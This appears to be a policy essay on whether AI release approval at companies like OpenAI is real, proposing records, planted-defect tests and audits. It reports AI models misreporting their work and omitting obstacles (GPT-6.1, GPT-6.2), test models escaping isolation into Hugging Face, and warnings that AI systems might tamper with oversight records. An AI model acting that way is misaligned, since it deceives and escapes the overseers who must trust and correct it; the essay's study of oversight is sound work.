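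The decision had some downside for OpenAI, which announced it a day before its annual developer conference, when it would normally want to talk about new products. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes a statement by Jain that the company has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. This model never reached customers, which is evidence that OpenAI does not approve every finished model.

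But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to drop the model. GPT-6 Astra, which had been on the market for less than a month, was better on both counts, so customers already had a better-behaved product. According to thezvi, Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Even a company with no safety review might drop an assistant that misreports its own work. A harder test of safety review would be a model that customers badly wanted but reviewers thought dangerous to other people.

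OpenAI also lost less than a whole model by shelving the release, since it hoped to train the same base model further and build later versions from it. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as the company's most capable model for complex professional projects.

If GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 are separate proposals, OpenAI refused one and approved the other. If GPT-6.2 is a revised version of the same proposal, OpenAI sent it back once and then approved it, so the final approval rate is 100%. Both descriptions are reasonable, and OpenAI has no duty to choose between them.

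Outsiders can't easily judge whether the revision fixed the problem. OpenAI reported that the GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, which measure how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. But thezvi notes that they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of how that model reported its work. The new fault may be much milder than the old one, but the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1, or whether OpenAI applied the same standard in November as in September.

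### Why announced refusals are an unusual sample

Approved models go on sale, so releases are easy to count. A refusal becomes public only if the company announces it or somebody leaks it. GPT-6.1 was expected within weeks, so OpenAI would have needed to explain its absence. If OpenAI had dropped a model six months before its planned release, when nobody outside the company knew of it, there might be no public record of the decision.

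Companies can also win praise by publicising some refusals. Jackson thinks OpenAI deserves "a fair bit of credit" for the decision, and thezvi gives the company "kudos" for being loud about it. The refusals that companies announce are therefore likely to be ones that outsiders would have noticed anyway or that make the company look responsible. Companies would be less likely to announce a refusal that exposed a quarrel between safety staff and management.

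The table includes seven OpenAI models, one of which, GPT-6.1, the company shelved. The resulting refusal rate of 14% is unreliable because the public doesn't know how many other candidates OpenAI considered and dropped. Even if the seven were a random sample of its decisions, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 58%. The GPT-6.1 decision does show that OpenAI can stop a model shortly before release and was willing to do so once.

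A better estimate would need several figures that OpenAI's announcements leave out:

- how many models or versions staff proposed for release
- how many versions changed before the formal decision, and why
- how many proposals their own developers withdrew
- whether anyone in the review disagreed with the outcome
- how long the reviewers spent on the evidence

OpenAI should have some of this information, because under its 2025 framework it documents the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation. For major releases, the company promises to publish the scope of testing, the results and its reasons for releasing the model, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, so the public could learn why OpenAI released a model without learning that its advisers had objected.

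Outside assessors may eventually fill some of the gap. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They may find faults in the evidence behind a later release decision, but they do not review how management makes that decision.

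### Clarke's argument inside a single company

Clarke attributed the surveillance court's approval rate to the effort applications take, the government's ability to predict rulings, and its practice of learning the judge's view before filing a final application. Each of these factors works differently when the applicant and the reviewer belong to the same company.

Developers at an AI company can predict their reviewers' decisions much more easily than applicants to the court can. They can ask the safety staff about a model months before release, and both sides can look at the same test results. Developers may also talk informally with members of the advisory group. Most serious objections should therefore surface long before the formal decision, and developers will fix the problem or drop the model. Clarke's argument applies more strongly to AI companies than to the court, so a company's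 final approval rate would probably be close to 100% even if its reviewers were excellent.

The approval rate would also be close to 100% if reviewers were timid. The Justice Department cannot replace surveillance court judges or overrule their decisions, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its advisers and can replace or overrule them. Developers who expect the chief executive to side with them have less reason to hold back a weak model, and reviewers who expect the same have less reason to object. Without a credible prospect of refusal, the self-screening in Carpenter and Ting's model breaks down. Sharing an employer makes approval easier to predict, but the prediction is less reassuring because developers have less reason to fear refusal.

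Clarke's argument also assumes that someone other than the applicant sets the standard. Congress wrote the law that surveillance applications must satisfy, and federal regulations list what an ethics board must find before it approves a study. An AI company largely writes its own standard and can revise it. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It may do so only if the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit what OpenAI can do, but the company itself decides whether it has met them.

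The Astra models also show how a company can end up writing a standard while deciding whether a model meets it. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. It announced the rewrite in August 2026, after concluding that Astra might already have reached that level. In a September post, it classed Astra as Critical and described the safeguards that a Critical model required. Those safeguards may well have been demanding, but OpenAI specified them when it already had a particular model that needed to meet them. A high approval rate under such conditions could reflect safer models or a standard adjusted to fit them. Telling the two apart requires comparing the standard before and after each decision.

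Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. That would make it harder for one company to change the standards alone, though the founders would all have an interest in standards that their own models could meet.

The premise about cost fits AI releases worst. Training a frontier model costs far more than preparing a wiretap request, but the company has spent most of that money before anybody asks for sign-off. Asking then adds little cost and could bring in a lot of revenue, so a company following Clarke's logic should ask even when approval is unlikely. The expense of training does give developers a reason to look for trouble early, because a fault found halfway through is cheaper to fix than one found at the end. It also puts pressure on whoever makes the final decision, because the money is already spent and customers are waiting.

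AI systems could remove the remaining effort of applying. A surveillance lawyer has to spend time to turn a good application into an excellent one, which limits the number of drafts. A company could have one model draft its safety case and another predict the reviewer's objections, then redraft until it predicted none.

Suppose a reviewer would spot a defect in nine out of ten versions of a safety case, depending on how the text presents the evidence. One ordinary submission would get the defect past the reviewer 10% of the time. If an AI system wrote 20 versions for the same model and could predict the reviewer's response to each, the chance that it would have at least one passing version to submit is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. That overstates the danger, since it treats the versions as independent, and a reviewer who understands the defect would look for it however the text was worded.

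Redrafting can also help, because a predicted objection may prompt the company to run a missing test or add a safeguard. Clarke had this kind of improvement in mind when he described the government improving its requests. When drafting takes little effort, though, neither the approval rate nor the number of drafts shows whether the company changed the model and its safeguards or only its argument for them.

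### Models that bypass the review

An approval rate covers only what was submitted for review, so the surveillance court's statistics left out the Bush administration's warrantless wiretaps. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without first getting approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft at first denied the report, then acknowledged the test. The story came out because a former OpenAI researcher spoke to the newspaper. The board's list of decisions would have had no entry for the test, because nobody had asked the board to approve it.

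OpenAI's current rules allow some releases to bypass its advisory group. The chief executive may decide on a release without the group, and the framework doesn't cover a release if an existing Safeguards Report already deals with its risks. The second rule is sensible, since reviewing every minor update would waste the group's time. But somebody has to judge that the update is minor, and if they are wrong, no review takes place. The advisory group settles ambiguous cases, but only if someone recognises them as ambiguous and brings them to the group.

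A similar misjudgment had serious consequences in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the escaped model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for training its most capable models, which takes about 20% more computing. The model was still unreleased and nobody had yet proposed to sell it, so no release decision had gone wrong.

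## What to record so that outsiders can tell whether AI release sign-off is real

OpenAI's files probably hold some of the evidence outsiders need, but the company chooses what to record, and outsiders can't tell what it left out. A better record would have an entry for every request to release a model, including requests to update models already on sale or widen access to them. It would also have fixed headings, so that a company couldn't drop a heading in a year when the answers looked bad.

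The table gives eleven headings, with what an outsider could learn from each and how a company could fake it.

| What to record | What it can reveal | How a company could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| First submission, kept beside the final version | Whether anything changed during review | Settle changes privately before submitting |
| Who or what wrote the evidence | Whether a model marked its own work | Put an employee's name on a model's text |
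| What each reviewer opened, and for how long | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the file | Leave the file open on a screen |
| Questions and answers | Whether reviewers engaged with the evidence | Have a model write the questions |
| Changes required, and whether each was material | Whether reviewers found defects | Leave errors in for reviewers to find |
| Conditions of approval | Whether approval limited the risk | Present limits the developers already planned as conditions |
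| Dissent | Whether anyone objected and lost | Discourage objections |
| Withdrawals | Refusals that never became formal | Drop the request before its entry opens |
| Reasons for approving as well as refusing | Whether the decision rests on the evidence | Reuse standard wording |
| Planted-defect results | The catch rate | Plant easy defects, or warn reviewers |
| Later incidents | Defects that reviewers missed | Define incidents narrowly |

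### Following a request through review

Most of the other headings depend on the first submission, because nobody can judge what reviewers changed without seeing what they received. *IRB records* (2020), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires institutions to keep copies of all the proposals their ethics boards review and the consent forms they approve, so an inspector can compare what was submitted with what was approved.

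There is a partial precedent at Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed.

A company could still swap the first file for a better one later. Hsu and colleagues propose attaching a content hash to each document that supports a claim about an AI agent's reliability. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single character in the file produces a different code. If a company published the hash on the day of submission, an auditor could later confirm that the file was the original, and competitors would learn nothing from the hash.

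Hashes don't stop developers from settling everything with reviewers before they submit. So the entry has to open at a moment that developers can't easily put off, such as when somebody first sets a release date or asks safety staff for pre-release tests. Otherwise the record would miss what happened before submission, just as the surveillance court's figures miss drafts that the government abandons after a discouraging early phone call.

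Hsu and colleagues suggest labelling the source of every statement about an agent as a measurement, the system's actual settings, a signed document, a named person's word, or no source at all. If two sources conflict, the record should show the conflict, as when a policy allows an agent only to read files but its login lets it change them. A release file would also need a label naming any AI model that wrote the test questions, marked the answers or drafted the summary. If an employee signs a summary that a model wrote, an auditor can ask the employee to explain it.

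A simple time log misses any work a reviewer did before the formal request. Utah judge Todd Shaughnessy told The Salt Lake Tribune in 2019 that an officer may have phoned the judge about a case beforehand. Reviewers at an AI company are often in a similar position, since they may have followed a model for months. The log should therefore cover all their work on the model and list which documents each of them opened.

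Ethics boards must also keep their correspondence with researchers, a requirement already in the 2002 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB records*. The number of questions a reviewer asked is almost no evidence of careful review now that a language model can write fifty sensible ones in a minute. The reviewer's response to a poor answer is more informative. If the developers replied that an important test was still running and the reviewer approved the release that afternoon, the question had little effect.

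For each change, the entry should give the text or safeguard before and after, who spotted the problem, and whether the change was material. Entries should cover changes to the release itself and changes to the evidence, which the surveillance court's published counts leave out.

When an approval comes with conditions, the record should name the person who checks them. Suppose a board lets a company give a model to 500 vetted customers, and a month later anyone can buy it. The entry for the original approval should point to the approved request to lift the limit. If there isn't one, the company widened the release without sign-off.

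### The decision and its consequences

Ethics board minutes must summarise contested issues as well as record the votes. AAHRPP's *Documenting discussions and decisions on research studies and activities*, a tip sheet from an organisation that accredits boards, adds that the summary belongs in the minutes even if the board accepts the protocol as submitted. Without it, the minutes would not show an argument that ended in approval. At an AI company, the equivalent is to record the advisory group's recommendation beside the chief executive's decision.

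A vote may be unanimous because dissenters fear the consequences of voting no. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and one of the two wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

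An anonymous reporting channel gives some protection against this. A 2026 Illinois law requires large developers to have one and to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of the reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Directors could compare these summaries with the release record. If three employees had complained about a release but its entry listed no objections, the directors would know to distrust the entry.

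The entry for a withdrawn request should include what the reviewers had told the developers before the withdrawal, and link to any later request for a model built on the same base. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 would then appear as linked requests, and readers could decide whether to count them as one proposal or two.

Explaining approvals is the least familiar requirement on the list. In 2019 Brian King, a Utah legislator, planned to sponsor a bill that would make judges highlight, copy or write out the part of a warrant application that showed probable cause. A libertarian think tank and the state's criminal defence lawyers backed the idea. Nobody had drafted the bill when The Salt Lake Tribune reported on it, but the courts were already resisting. Michael Drechsel, a court administrator, said the real question was whether judges approved warrants without probable cause, and that the courts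 had seen no sign of it. That is the right question, but an auditor could answer it more easily if judges marked the passage they relied on.

Highlighting a passage takes seconds, and software could do it for the judge. AI companies could also have each reviewer name the strongest evidence against release and explain why it wasn't strong enough to stop it. Someone who hadn't read the file would struggle to do that without a model's help. Requiring reasons for approvals also removes the incentive to approve that Utah's software gives judges.

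A tester could plant a defect in a release file without creating a fake model, for example by replacing one set of test results with results from an earlier version of the model. The tester would tell the reviewers after they vote and before anything goes on sale. AI companies already let outsiders attack some of their internal safeguards. METR's *Updates* (2026) describes a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, but the exercise didn't test the people who approve releases.

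Developers in Illinois must report critical safety incidents, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and each report could link to the sign-off entry for the release involved. An auditor could then check whether the defect was visible in the file and whether anyone had asked about it. If it was visible and nobody asked, the reviewers missed it, but if it wasn't in the file, the testing had failed and more careful reading wouldn't have helped. A period without incidents is weak evidence of good review, since a dangerous defect may go unexploited by chance.

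### What existing rules leave out

No existing rule covers the whole list. The US Code's *Annual reports* (2019), the law behind the surveillance court's annual reports, mainly requires numbers. The courts must publish how many applications the government submitted, how many orders the judges granted, modified and denied, and which outside experts they appointed. The law doesn't require them to report how long the judges took or why they approved an application. It also doesn't define "modified" or "denied", so the courts' administrators had to supply the rule that counts some abandoned drafts as denials.

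The government also checks the report for classified information before publication. In its report for 2024, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts withheld the number of Section 702 certifications because the Justice Department said the number was classified.

The EU's AI Act will require more detailed logs for systems it classes as high-risk, such as tools for screening job applicants. Article 14 requires people to oversee these systems, as Gaube and colleagues note, and Article 12 requires the systems to be able to log events automatically while they run. An auditor could use the logs to study how recruiters respond to a tool's suggestions, but the logs wouldn't show why the developer thought the tool was fit to release.

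Gaube and colleagues offer a template that comes closer to a release record. Organisations use it to record what their overseers may do, what rules they follow when deciding, and the reasons for their decisions. When the researchers tried it on a hiring system, they found a risk that each of two official overseers would leave the job to the other, so completing the template can help an organisation before any auditor reads it. But the template describes how oversight should work, so a company could complete it perfectly and still have reviewers who approve everything.

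European data-protection regulators addressed token approval in guidelines that they revised in 2018. The guidelines cover decisions about individuals, such as refusing someone a loan. Under them, a review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The regulators also tell organisations to record how far people take part and at what stage, but they don't require a test of whether the reviewer would notice a bad decision.

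The Illinois law is the first in the United States to require independent audits of AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that, from 2028, an outside auditor must check each year whether a large developer has complied with the law and assess its internal controls. The developer must give the auditor whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California and New York have comparable laws but don't require independent audits.

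The audit covers the law's requirements for the safety framework that each developer writes for itself, so how much the auditor learns about sign-off will depend heavily on that framework. A developer that never promised to log reading time or to plant defects might pass without doing either. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit, so the public will see even less than the auditor.

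Developers must also provide machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. That would make it easier to compare companies. But evaluators may be formally involved and still see little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that people who test models for dangerous capabilities often have limited access, information and time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

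### Two boards with the same approval rate

An invented example shows how the headings work together. Two AI companies each have a release board that has approved all 24 requests it received. An outside tester planted the same six defects in both boards' files.

| | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Changes required | 11, all material | 14, all to wording |
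| Median time spent on a request | 9 hours | 20 minutes |
| Planted defects caught | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The approval rates are identical, and Board B required more changes. Board A did much better on planted defects, catching five of six while Board B caught one of six, but the numbers are small. Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a split at least this uneven if the boards are equally good and the tests are independent and equally hard. Under those assumptions, the six catches can fall among the twelve tests in 924 equally likely ways. Board A makes at least five of the catches in 37 of them, and Board B does in another 37, so the two-sided *p* value is 74/924, or about 0.08.

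A gap this wide would occur by chance about 8% of the time, more than the 5% researchers usually accept. Board A's true catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to almost 100%, and Board B's from under 1% to 64%.

The other headings strengthen the case against Board B. Its median review time is 20 minutes, so it spent no longer than that on at least half of its requests. If a typical file has 30,000 words, a reviewer reading 238 words a minute would need just over two hours to finish it, and in 20 minutes would get through about 4,800 words, or 16%.

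Board B could defend each result. Its developers might write better files than Board A's, leaving nothing material to change. Its reviewers might know the models so well that 20 minutes is enough. And it might have been unlucky with the planted defects, since a board that catches half of them on average would catch at most one of six about 11% of the time.

These defences are hard to reconcile. Reviewers who knew the models that well should have caught more than one of the six defective test files. Good files would explain why Board B changed only wording in its real requests, but not why it approved the other five test files. To believe that Board B is as good as Board A, an outsider would have to accept all the defences at once, including bad luck.

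Board A's results need the same scrutiny. Its nine hours could include a lot of time when the file was open but nobody was reading, though idle time doesn't help anyone catch defects. Its developers might have left faults in the files on purpose. That would explain the 11 material changes, but not the five catches, as long as the tester was independent and nobody on the board knew which files were fake.

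A board in a hurry will tend both to miss defects and to confine itself to wording, so the second bad sign adds less evidence than the first, and it would be wrong to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. Board A missed one defect in six and might do worse with defects that the tester didn't think of, so the records don't prove that it is good.

The results of the planted tests matter most for interpreting the other records. If Board B had also caught five of the six planted defects, its short reviews and minor changes would look like the work of experts who receive good files. More tests would also help. If the tester had planted twelve defects with each board and found the same rates, 10 of 12 against 2 of 12, the *p* value would be about 0.003. But the planted files would have made up a third of everything each board saw.

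### How companies could game the record

Companies will want the records that outsiders read to look good. Suppose a regulator, suspicious of perfect approval rates, told every board to refuse at least 5% of requests. Board B could meet the quota by refusing two requests for models that the company had already decided to replace. Its approval rate would fall to 92%, while Board A's would stay at 100% if it ignored the quota, but Board B would be no better at finding defects.

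For this reason, nobody should set a target for refusals. When a board refuses a request, an auditor can check whether the refusal hurt the company, for instance because it had set a launch date or promised the model to customers.

Reviewers can pad their time by leaving a file open over lunch, and page-by-page logs only make this more tedious. It is better for auditors to question very short reviews and give no credit for long ones. Padding could still help a reviewer who would otherwise look too fast, but that reviewer could be caught by missing a planted defect.

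Errors that developers deliberately leave in for reviewers to find are harder to detect. Developers could submit a file with three obvious faults, accept the reviewers' corrections, and give the board three material changes for its record. The first submission alone wouldn't expose this, so the auditor also needs the developers' earlier drafts and test results. If those show that the developers already knew about a fault, its correction doesn't count as a material change.

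Developers who know that an auditor may read their drafts could stop writing down doubts that would be useful to reviewers. An auditor could reduce this risk by reading drafts for only a few requests, chosen at random after the decision.

AI systems make the written parts of the record easy to fake. A model could produce probing questions, a thoughtful dissent and a page of reasons for every release, all consistent with one another. The best check may be an interview in which an auditor picks an entry without warning and asks the reviewer why a particular result didn't worry them. Reviewers who did the work might have forgotten some details, but they should be able to explain the decision.

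A model might also tamper with the release record. In October 2026, METR argued that AI systems could start covering up evidence of their misbehaviour, and that companies should protect the tools they use to observe these systems as they would critical infrastructure. A release record needs the same protection if the company's own agents can access it.

### Who should hold the record and who should check it

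Neither the developers nor the reviewers should hold the only copy of the sign-off record, since both have something to hide if a release goes wrong. An official who answers to the board of directors could keep the record in a system that lets people add entries but not alter old ones, and an outside auditor could hold hashes of the entries.

Developers should keep the release record for as long as they deploy the model and for at least five years afterwards, because a defect may come to light long after everyone who approved the model has left. Illinois requires developers to keep unredacted audit reports on frontier models for the same period, according to DLA Piper (2026).

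Much of the record can't be public. A test report might explain how to get around a model's safeguards, and a reviewer's notes might reveal how to copy the model. Under the law on the surveillance court, if the court finds that appointing an outside expert would be inappropriate, Congress receives the text of the finding and the public sees only the number of findings. An AI company could similarly publish its totals and a short statement of reasons for each release, and show an auditor everything else.

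The split works only if someone independent checks what the company holds back. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal systems, along with company hardware and office space. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

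METR (2025), a review of a pilot risk report from Anthropic, found that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. But a report can also omit evidence without marking a redaction. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a later report that had no specific redactions but relied substantially on internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised. METR didn't assess whether these omissions were appropriate. A release record should therefore list every document the reviewers used, including those whose contents stay secret.

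Outside evaluators are in a much stronger position than they were a few years ago. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and was not formally expected to inform release decisions. But no public commitment appears to prevent Anthropic from ending the present arrangement, and Reuters reports concern among experts that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

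Evaluators may also have financial ties to the developers they assess. Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Illinois addresses part of this problem by barring auditors from having any financial interest in the developer beyond their fee, which can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

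The developer would still choose and pay its auditor, much as drug companies pay independent ethics boards. According to DLA Piper, a bipartisan draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the organisations that do such audits. If the government could withdraw a licence, an auditor would risk losing that as well as a client.

Some critics doubt that a handful of people can check a company of this size. Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people would spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell's company sells security services, so he has an interest in more auditing, but he is probably right that six people are too few for a general review of everything a developer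 does.

Checking a release record is a much smaller task than checking an ethics board's records. An auditor could trace all 24 of Board A's requests from first submission to release, whereas FDA inspectors look at no more than three studies when they visit an ethics board.

Even a well-informed auditor may be reluctant to compare companies. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot assessment of several AI developers, that it tried not to invite comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. It also wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to assessors and to the public. Board B's record looks suspicious largely because readers can compare it with Board A's. If every company had to publish the same few totals, readers could compare companies without waiting for an evaluator to risk its access by doing so.
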